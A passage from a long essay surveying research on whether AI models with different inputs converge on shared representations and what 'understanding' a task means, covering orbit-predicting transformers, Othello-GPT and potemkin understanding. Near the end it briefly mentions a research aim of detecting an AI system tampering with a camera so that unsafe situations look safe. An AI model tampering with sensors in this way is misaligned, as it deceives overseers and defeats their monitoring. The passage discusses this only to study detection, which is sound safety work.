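Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. In their model, the vector for an item X is

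f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the item has, such as "fruit" or "round", and it is the same for every network. M gives a particular network's weight for each attribute, and A gives the direction that represents that attribute. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and η is noise. A lemon and an orange share many attributes, so they are close together under most weights, but how close depends on the weights, which differ between networks.

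In support, Bangachev and colleagues found that language models' representations agree more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if more data reduces noise. They also extracted attribute-like features from various networks, and these often agreed more closely across networks than the original vectors did. But they assume in their model that every network registers every attribute with at least some minimum weight. A robot without a camera registers no colours, so for agents with different sensors, they are assuming part of what is in dispute.

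Philosophers have raised a more basic objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't settle what a representation is about, because of the "disjunction problem". An internal state that occurs whenever there is a horse, and also when there is a cow on a dark night, could represent "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "horse or cow in the dark" and never be mistaken. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different modalities agree, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not itself a representation.

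### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues propose the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, under which a system's representations depend on the constraints it develops under. These include an animal's surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, or a network's architecture, training data and objective. On this view, two systems agree to the extent that their constraints overlap, so agreement should normally be partial and doesn't require that all systems converge on the same representation.

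The hypothesis allows for some universal representations. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, and perhaps every animal that moves represents obstacles in some form. The blind navigator would fit this pattern, since its memory records its collisions.

The two hypotheses differ most over the parts of representations that systems don't share. If there is one best representation, these parts are errors specific to each system. Bosch and colleagues argue that many of these differences are systematic and useful. They cite the Bogong moth, which uses neurons tuned to the stars as a compass, and the mantis shrimp, which has sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in people. Patterns of brain connectivity differ more between species that are further apart in evolution. Among people, experience with reading, cars or even Pokémon can produce specialised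 regions in the brain. Most conventionally trained vision networks recognise objects largely by texture, while people rely more on shape.

The animal examples are weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues' Platonic hypothesis than they seem. A moth has different information from a shrimp and performs only a few tasks, and the hypothesis makes no prediction for such a case. The difference between texture and shape is stronger evidence because it appears consistently across many networks.

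Bosch and colleagues also explain why today's networks agree so well with one another. People took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the architectures, so the networks all share a human-centred Umwelt. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compare language models with brain scans, and read them as support for the Platonic hypothesis. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. But one that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions found that this advantage shrank or reversed, and another found near-maximal agreement after training on only 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so either hypothesis would predict some agreement with human brains.

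Bosch and colleagues propose telling the two apart by training networks with data, objectives and architectures much further from human ones, for example using smells or echoes as data. They predict that systems will form separate clusters, with those in each cluster sharing representations suited to their similar constraints. It would count against their view if networks with very different constraints agreed as closely as networks with similar ones, or if the unshared parts of the representations varied as much between training runs of one system as between different systems.

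However, the hypothesis can explain almost any agreement after the fact. Light-sensing organs evolved several times independently, which Bosch and colleagues attribute to constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level". Unless researchers specify beforehand which constraints matter and how much they overlap, they could explain every unexpected match this way.

### Language, vision and action

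Most of this evidence comes from models that predict or classify. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) instead trained ten networks to act, carrying out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small simulated room. The networks started with no knowledge of language and learned by copying a program that always took the correct action. They succeeded in about 85% to 95% of attempts, depending on the task.

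Milano and Nolfi then compared the vectors the networks had learned for all 108 possible instructions with those of existing language models and of the text-reading parts of two vision-language models. Since every model received the same sentences, the comparison is between ways of learning what a sentence means, not between sensors.

With k = 15, the action networks shared 66–70% of neighbours with three modern language models and one vision-language model, BLIP. (The paper's summary gives a slightly higher range, 70–73%.) The language models shared 83–93% with one another, and the figure for random vectors was 13%. The action networks shared only 31% with CLIP, the other vision-language model, and 35% with BERT. Milano and Nolfi interpret these results as evidence that language, vision and action converge on partly shared structures of meaning.

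Comparing each sentence's 15 nearest neighbours is a very coarse measure when there are only 108 sentences. The instructions combine six phrases ("go to", "avoid" and so on) with three kinds of object and six colours, so each sentence shares its phrase with 17 others. If two models agreed only on which sentences share a phrase, and ordered the sentences within each group at random, their expected overlap would be k/17 for k neighbours, or about 88% for 15.

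| Neighbours compared | Groups only, random order (calculated) | Action networks and Llama | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The measured overlap is somewhat below the calculated overlap in every row. The systems could produce this much overlap by agreeing on a few large groups of sentences, without agreeing on which sentences within a group are most alike. Grouping by colour would give the same figures, since each colour also occurs in 18 sentences. The results don't rule out finer agreement, but they fit the pattern Koepke and colleagues found with images.

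Milano and Nolfi warn that the vocabulary and the simulated world are very simple, and that similar geometry doesn't show that the models use these representations for the same purpose.

### Do general agents need the same world model?

Experiments on current networks can't settle what more capable ones will do, so theoretical arguments matter here. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

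Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its failure rate δ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent: if the best agent would succeed with probability p, this one succeeds with probability at least p(1 − δ). Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

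|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is one half and the agent is ideal for goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and sees which option it pursues. Suppose a door opens on some unknown share of pushes. The agent must get it open either at most 20 times in 50 pushes or more than 20 times, and it has to commit to one option with its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely one. The observer can estimate how often the door opens by changing the threshold of 20 until the agent switches.

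Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a trained agent in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

Two general agents in the same environment would therefore contain roughly the same world model, whatever their architecture or training. This is a stronger reason to expect convergence than similar neighbours. But the theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state at every step. As in the argument from PMI, agents that meet this condition can differ in the format of their inputs but not in the information those inputs carry. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with only partial observations would have to learn. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026)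 appears from its title to extend the theorem to that case. By premise 1, an agent still could not respond to a difference that never reaches its inputs.

The theorem also applies only to agents that are general enough. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The blind navigator looks further ahead, but its goals are all of one kind, a point to reach, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that someone could calculate a world model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses one to plan or that two agents store it in a similar form.

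John Wentworth and David Lorell have a different argument, which comes closer to the case of unequal sensors. They ask when one agent's internal concepts must be translatable into another's, given that both predict the same observations equally well. Their answer is a "natural latent", a hidden quantity Λ that meets two conditions:

- Once Λ is known, the separate parts of the observations tell an agent nothing more about one another.
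- Each part is enough on its own to work out Λ.

The temperature of a tank of gas is nearly an example. Measurements at opposite ends are related only because the temperature is the same at both, and a good measurement at either end reveals it.

If X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the observations, the second condition means that Λ = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂) for some functions g₁ and g₂. Suppose another agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ by its own quantity M, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Then g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂) are also independent given M, but they are always equal, so they must have a single fixed value once M is known. M therefore determines Λ, and the second agent has the concept too, whatever else it tracks. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions do.

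Because each part is enough by itself, an agent that senses only X₁ and one that senses only X₂ can both work out Λ. This suggests that different sensors should lead to shared representations of the facts that show up in all of them. A wall shows up in a depth image and in a failed move. An object's category shows up in both its picture and its caption, while its exact pose usually shows up only in the picture. This would explain the coarse agreement between text and images, although nobody designed those experiments to test it. But being able to work out Λ doesn't mean an agent will. The agent that crosses the corridor without a sensor has no use for any hidden quantity, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument covers only agents that predict their observations well.

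### Would shared representations mean shared strategies?

Even if capable systems converge on the same representations, they may still use different strategies, which are the subject of Premise 4. A strategy also depends on what an agent does with its representations. For example, retraining only the last layer of a network could make an agent head for the left end of a corridor instead of the right. The earlier layers would be unchanged, so comparing them before and after retraining would give a perfect similarity score despite the change in behavior.

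Systems can also keep behaving alike even though their internal representations don't match, as in work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues that Koepke and colleagues cite.

The blind navigators are a more natural example. Their memories contain a rough floor plan, as do those of many robots that engineers build with laser scanners, but the agents follow the walls where such a robot could cut across the room. In the memory transplants, the two agents also took different routes with the same map. The first was still building the map as it moved, while the second already had it and took a more direct route. The example is weaker as evidence that different sensors lead to the same map, since it is unclear whether agents with a depth camera keep one.

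An agent's strategy includes how it gets information, which is the part its sensors affect most directly. The alignment measures miss this part because both systems are given a complete set of pictures or sentences and don't have to search for anything. In the two-door task, the teacher and the learner hold the same belief when they open the door, but the learner had to look for the prize first, while the teacher could already see it.

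## What it means to understand a task

Whether the teacher and the learner understand the two-door task equally well depends on what understanding is. According to premise 5, the way an agent solves a task is part of understanding it. Some accounts of understanding imply this, and others contradict it.

### Four accounts

The simplest account equates understanding with reliable performance over a wide enough range of conditions. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a similar framework that defines understanding in terms of questions, answers and explanations that can vary from case to case. Supporters can point out that teachers and examiners have always judged understanding mostly by performance. On this account, two agents that perform equally well over the chosen range have the same understanding, whatever their sensors. The blind navigator and the agent with the depth camera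 understand equally well how to reach a point in a house, but the agent with the camera better understands how to get there by a short route.

On a stricter account, an agent understands a task only if it has a world model, from which it can work out what would happen if conditions changed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, treat a world model as a set of possible states plus a rule that assigns each history to one of them. If two histories lead to the same state, an agent with that model should give the same answer for both to any question that depends only on the state. Two agents with different sensors understand the same thing if their models agree about the effects of the same changes. On this account, an agent can succeed at a task without understanding any of it. In the seven-cell corridor, for example, the agent that reads its position and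 goes straight to cell 3 takes the fewest possible moves, but it has no memory and predicts nothing.

Many philosophers think of understanding as a grasp of how things connect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) builds on this idea and distinguishes three levels. A system has conceptual understanding if it connects the many appearances of one thing, such as a bridge in photographs and in texts in several languages. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links things by facts and updates those links when the facts change. It has principled understanding, the highest level, if it grasps a rule that unifies many facts. For example, one person may have memorised that 10 + 3 = 1 and 11 + 4 = 3 on a clock face, while another sees that both follow from going round a circle. On this account, agents with different inputs may or may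 not find the same rule, but if they do, they have the same principled understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, doubt that there is only one kind of understanding. They describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are compressed mental models that include causes and need little data. A language model may instead succeed by using statistical correlations on a scale no person could manage, and they suggest that this could be a new mode of understanding. They compare such modes to species that suit different environments. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether two agents understand a task equally well without specifying the mode. The account leaves plenty of room for inputs to matter, but it is the least definite of the four because, as *Understanding Understanding* points out, Mitchell and Krakauer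 do not define understanding or say how to measure it.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its replies in an enormous table. Intuitively it understands nothing, yet it would pass any test that the table covers, which is a problem for the performance account. One answer is that nobody could build the machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so anything that converses well over a wide range must be doing more than looking up replies. This makes good performance strong evidence of understanding. But anyone who gives this answer accepts that the machine would lack understanding even if it performed well, and so that performance is only evidence of understanding.

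For a small task such as addition modulo 59, it is easy to build a stored list that answers every question, as a good clock or pizza network does. Beckmann and Queloz describe a network that moved from something like a list to something like a clock. Nanda and colleagues trained it on some of the sums modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. It soon got nearly all the training sums right but few of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and found that it had first memorised the sums and then formed a circuit that adds angles. A training penalty on large weights finally removed the memorised answers. This change can't be detected from the network's score on the training sums, which was nearly perfect before and after.

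The researchers could detect the change from behaviour only because they had held some sums back from training. If a network has trained on every sum, a table can match it on every question. Changing the conditions doesn't do much to distinguish them either. Without further training, neither could add modulo 114, since the network's circles are built for 113. Beckmann and Queloz would still credit the network with "crystallized" understanding, meaning that it found a principle during training but can't find a new one afterwards. The performance account gives no grounds for preferring the network to the table, so anyone who thinks only the network understands addition has already accepted premise 5.

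### Shapes and colours without sight

In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which by sight if they became able to see. Both men thought not. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011) with five young people in India who had been blind from birth and had just had surgery. The participants could match objects by touch alone and by sight alone, but when they had to pick out by sight an object they had felt, they did little better than guess. Those who took the test again later did much better, in some cases within days.

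Touch and sight each carry enough information to work out an object's shape. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with different sensors can arrive at the same concept in roughly this situation. The participants could tell shapes apart by touch and by sight but could not yet connect the two, so an agent may have the information needed for a shared concept before it has formed one. On the performance account, they understood shape within each sense but not across the two. Someone who requires a world model could say that they had either two separate models of shape or one model not yet connected to sight. Their fast improvement fits the second description better, though there were only five participants.

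People perceive colour only through sight, but *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim et al., 2021) found that adults blind from birth made much the same inferences as sighted adults about which things share a colour. Two bananas probably do, and so do two stop signs, because their colour has a purpose, while two cars may well not. The blind participants also reasoned this way about invented objects and gave similar explanations to sighted participants. They were, however, less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. These results are nearly the reverse of Locke's view that a blind person could learn facts about colour, such as that marigolds are yellow, but could not understand it.

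This result is strong evidence against tying understanding to a particular sense. If understanding is the grasp of unifying principles, blind and sighted people share an understanding of colour and differ mainly over individual facts. Inputs still matter, because blind people hear sighted people talk about colour, and this shared input apparently carries enough of the structure. But language doesn't convey how red looks. Mitchell and Krakauer report a similar argument about language models, which can use the word "tickle" but have never felt one.

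In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model that learns only from text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The evidence from blind participants doesn't settle this question, because they can also hear and have handled objects such as bananas all their lives, so they can connect most of their words to something other than words.

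### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues used this history to ask whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law that explains them.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using orbits from our own solar system and giving it 1% of the true forces. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples, because the force follows simply from the masses and positions.

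The researchers also trained it to output the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled the law. When a comparison model received the true state of each system, the same kind of search recovered the law every time.

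The comparison is a little unfair, because the true state includes the masses. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a heavier and a lighter planet can follow the same orbit under different forces. This is aliasing, and by premise 1 no network could tell the two planets apart from their orbits alone. But aliasing can't be the whole explanation, because a network that used Newton's law and lacked only the planet's mass should still have produced forces that fall with the square of the distance.

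Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure largely to the network's inputs. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn during training which positions were close together. The corridor's row of switches poses the same problem on a much smaller scale. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion symbols, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly from its vectors for the 7,000 symbols (R² of about 0.86), which left the network without the accurate positions it needed to calculate distances.

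Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. The later study attributes this to small errors that build up as a network predicts one step after another, and prevents it by adding noise to the past positions during training. The researchers then varied how many past positions the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

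r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives the two latest positions has everything in this formula except a, which it has to compute. A network with a hundred positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes suggest that the networks did just this.

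| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The researchers call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. In principle, the extra positions add almost no information, since two exact positions a known time apart already determine the orbit around a sun of known mass. But the extra positions make the ellipse much easier to extract, especially from noisy data. The results are good evidence for premise 3 and, unlike most of the sensor experiments, they cover internal computation. They are weaker evidence for premise 4, because the two networks did not perform equally well. The probes also show only that a network encodes the force or the ellipse, not that it uses them.

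The Keplerian network has the lower prediction error, but someone who thinks that understanding means grasping the unifying principle will prefer the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues take this view and speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike any in its training.

### Two tests of the same board

Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to propose legal moves even in parts of the game left out of its training. A nonlinear probe recovered the board from the model's internal state, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly for "mine" and "yours". Whether a disc is "mine"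 depends on both its colour and whose turn it is, so no weighted sum can convert one description into the other, as in the example of the room with the door.

Researchers also changed a disc in the model's internal board, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. The internal board is therefore a representation in the sense used here. Beckmann and Queloz count it as a clear case of state-of-the-world understanding.

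Vafa and colleagues got a less favourable result with their own Othello models. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. If the model relies on the board, two games that lead to the same board should get the same label. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect), a transformer scored 0.70 with Othello training and 0.71 without it. Othello training improved this score for four other architectures, but it made all five worse at giving different boards different labels. A similar problem appeared on a line of five positions, much like the corridor. The transformer's top prediction there was always a legal move, but the model scored only 0.48 for treating histories that end in the same position alike.

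These findings are compatible, because a model can use its internal board to choose moves without drawing on it to learn something new. Altering the board tests the first ability, and the labels test the second. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They suggest that the models group boards by which moves come next. But that grouping is not sufficient in the sense defined for the ring of gates, because two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones a turn later. A model that keeps choosing legal moves must retain more than this grouping, even if it makes little use of that extra information in new tasks.

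Beckmann and Queloz accept that such models are a "motley mix" of mechanisms, only some of which amount to understanding. Nanda and colleagues saw signs that Othello-GPT relies less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are then enough. In language models, researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content sounds can override it. Whether a model understands logic may therefore depend on the question it is given. The three levels of understanding apply more naturally to mechanisms than to whole systems.

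### Exams made for people

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about its subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can infer a person's understanding from so few answers because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake.

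To state this exactly, let an interpretation f of a concept label every possible example as valid or invalid. Write f\* for the correct interpretation and F_h for all the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set with the property that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every question in the exam S correctly must therefore have the right interpretation, f\*. This doesn't follow for a language model, whose possible interpretations form a different set, F_l. If F_l contains a wrong interpretation that agrees with f\* on S, the model can pass the exam and still fail on other questions. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages. If we treat the exam as a sensor for interpretations, a potemkin is a case of aliasing, because a right and a wrong interpretation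 produce the same reading.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a human exam is valid for models if F_l = F_h, that is, if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. This condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary. The exam would still be valid if models misunderstood things in ways no person does, as long as some question in S exposed each of those misunderstandings.

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they were still wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example of it, compared with 50% for guessing. They were wrong 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. (The paper doubles the error rate for judging examples, to 0.55,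 so that guessing counts as 1.) GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

The argument depends on the claim that any person who can define these concepts can also use them. Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim with examples of errors that no competent person would make, rather than a comparison group of people. They concede that a student might recite the quadratic formula without understanding it. When they counted only models that had also answered several questions about examples correctly, performance on further questions improved only modestly.

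In a second, automated test, models that had answered a question correctly wrote new questions on the same topic, answered them, and graded their own answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But an arithmetic error can produce the same disagreement as a misunderstood concept, so the true rate of misunderstanding may be below this bound.

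The paper also tested whether models judged their own examples to be valid, and it concludes that the failures come from incoherence and not just from wrong ideas. This explanation fits some models better than others. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks after giving a correct definition. Because it rarely contradicted itself, these failures look more like a student's misconceptions than like incoherence.

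These models are now old, but newer ones show related gaps, such as the one between producing correct grids and finding the intended rules on the ARC puzzles. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) adds an example that depends on the input. It tested models on questions about what people believe, including those in a benchmark called HiToM. Removing the multiple-choice options from HiToM dramatically raised the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model. The models' written reasoning suggested that, when given options, they had looked for the most likely match instead of working out an answer. Like the spacecraft's count of inspected points, the options were information the models would have done better to ignore.

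### What a representation is about

Looking inside a model doesn't settle what it understands either, because a pattern in the model can mirror part of the world without representing it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that such correspondences are easy to find. For example, the seven states of a counter can be paired in order with the cells of the corridor, but also with the days of the week. A correspondence can also be indirect. Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words inside BERT and two similar models modestly resembles the arrangement of the colours themselves. Those models may represent colours, or they may represent only how people use colour words, which in turn reflects the colours.

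The usual reply is that an internal structure represents something if the system also uses the correspondence between them to perform a task, and if the closeness of that correspondence explains why the system succeeds. Williams's example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active in a particular location. In several models of how rats plan routes, the links between these cells help to find the shortest path, and this works because strongly linked cells stand for adjacent places. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also appeals to function, and draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's point that a function need not come from evolution. A system can acquire one by learning from its successes and failures, so trained networks are candidates for having representations.

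The seven-cell corridor shows that this reply narrows down what an internal state represents but doesn't always leave one candidate. The agent whose sensor fires in cell 0 has internal states that record one, two and three steps to the right. These states match both the number of steps taken and the cell the agent is in. The agent succeeds because they match the cell, so they represent its position. If it slipped and lost a step, they would be wrong and it would stop in the wrong place. But its memory before the first step right could represent either "I am at the mark" or "I am at the wall". With seven cells, both explain every success, and only an extra cell would tell them apart.

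Text-only models raise a further difficulty, because their tasks seem to consist of producing words, and success at that might never depend on anything beyond words. Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts to answer one of the islanders. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts without being able to connect the word to a coconut. Williams thinks text-only models might still meet the condition about use, but says that finding a correspondence is not enough to show that they do.

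### What one can infer from a score

If a model gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right, it should get about 95% on another sample from the same source, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that this holds even for a model with potemkin understanding. To conclude more than this from the score, we need a premise about what else could have produced it. For people, we get that premise from long experience of how students go wrong. Premise 3 gives a reason to expect two agents with different inputs to make different mistakes, so a test that exposes the misunderstandings of one may miss those of the other.

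Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the possible answers helped to predict which was right. When they changed the test so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did about as well as chance. An evaluator who wants to claim more than a score has to rule out other explanations for the score one at a time, by changing the conditions, asking for the same knowledge in another form, altering the model's internal states, or teaching it something new. In the Othello experiments, models that did better on the test with arbitrary labels also learned to answer new questions about the board more successfully, such as which player had more discs.

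All of these checks need someone who knows the right answer. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on how to find out what an AI system knows, considers a case in which people have only sensor readings. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In the paper's example, scientists don't know the rules and have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors fired independently, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, and they train a model that predicts the readings well. They want to use the model to tell whether a glider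 caused a particular pair of readings.

ARC proposes looking inside the model for the reason the two readings go together. If the model simulates the grid, the reason is that the five cells sometimes appear by chance and nothing gets in their way. For a new pair of readings, the method checks whether those events occurred in the simulation. But the reason includes where gliders usually come from, so if some unusual structure produces a stream of gliders, the method will probably report an anomaly even though the gliders are real. It would then be detecting anything unusual, when the scientists wanted it to detect gliders. ARC suggests searching for the latest common cause of both readings, which would leave out the glider's origin, but isn't sure this will work.

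In the intended application, ARC wants to distinguish camera images of people who really are safe from images that look the same because a person or an AI system has tampered with the camera. A model that predicts the images perfectly gets the same score in both cases.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't guarantee that the model shares the scientists' concept here. The argument requires each sensor to be enough on its own to reveal the glider, and B fires after only about a tenth of A's firings. Another model could reproduce all the frequencies above using only the rule that B fires 100 steps after A about one time in ten. It would score as well on those readings as the model that simulates the grid, but without representing a glider.
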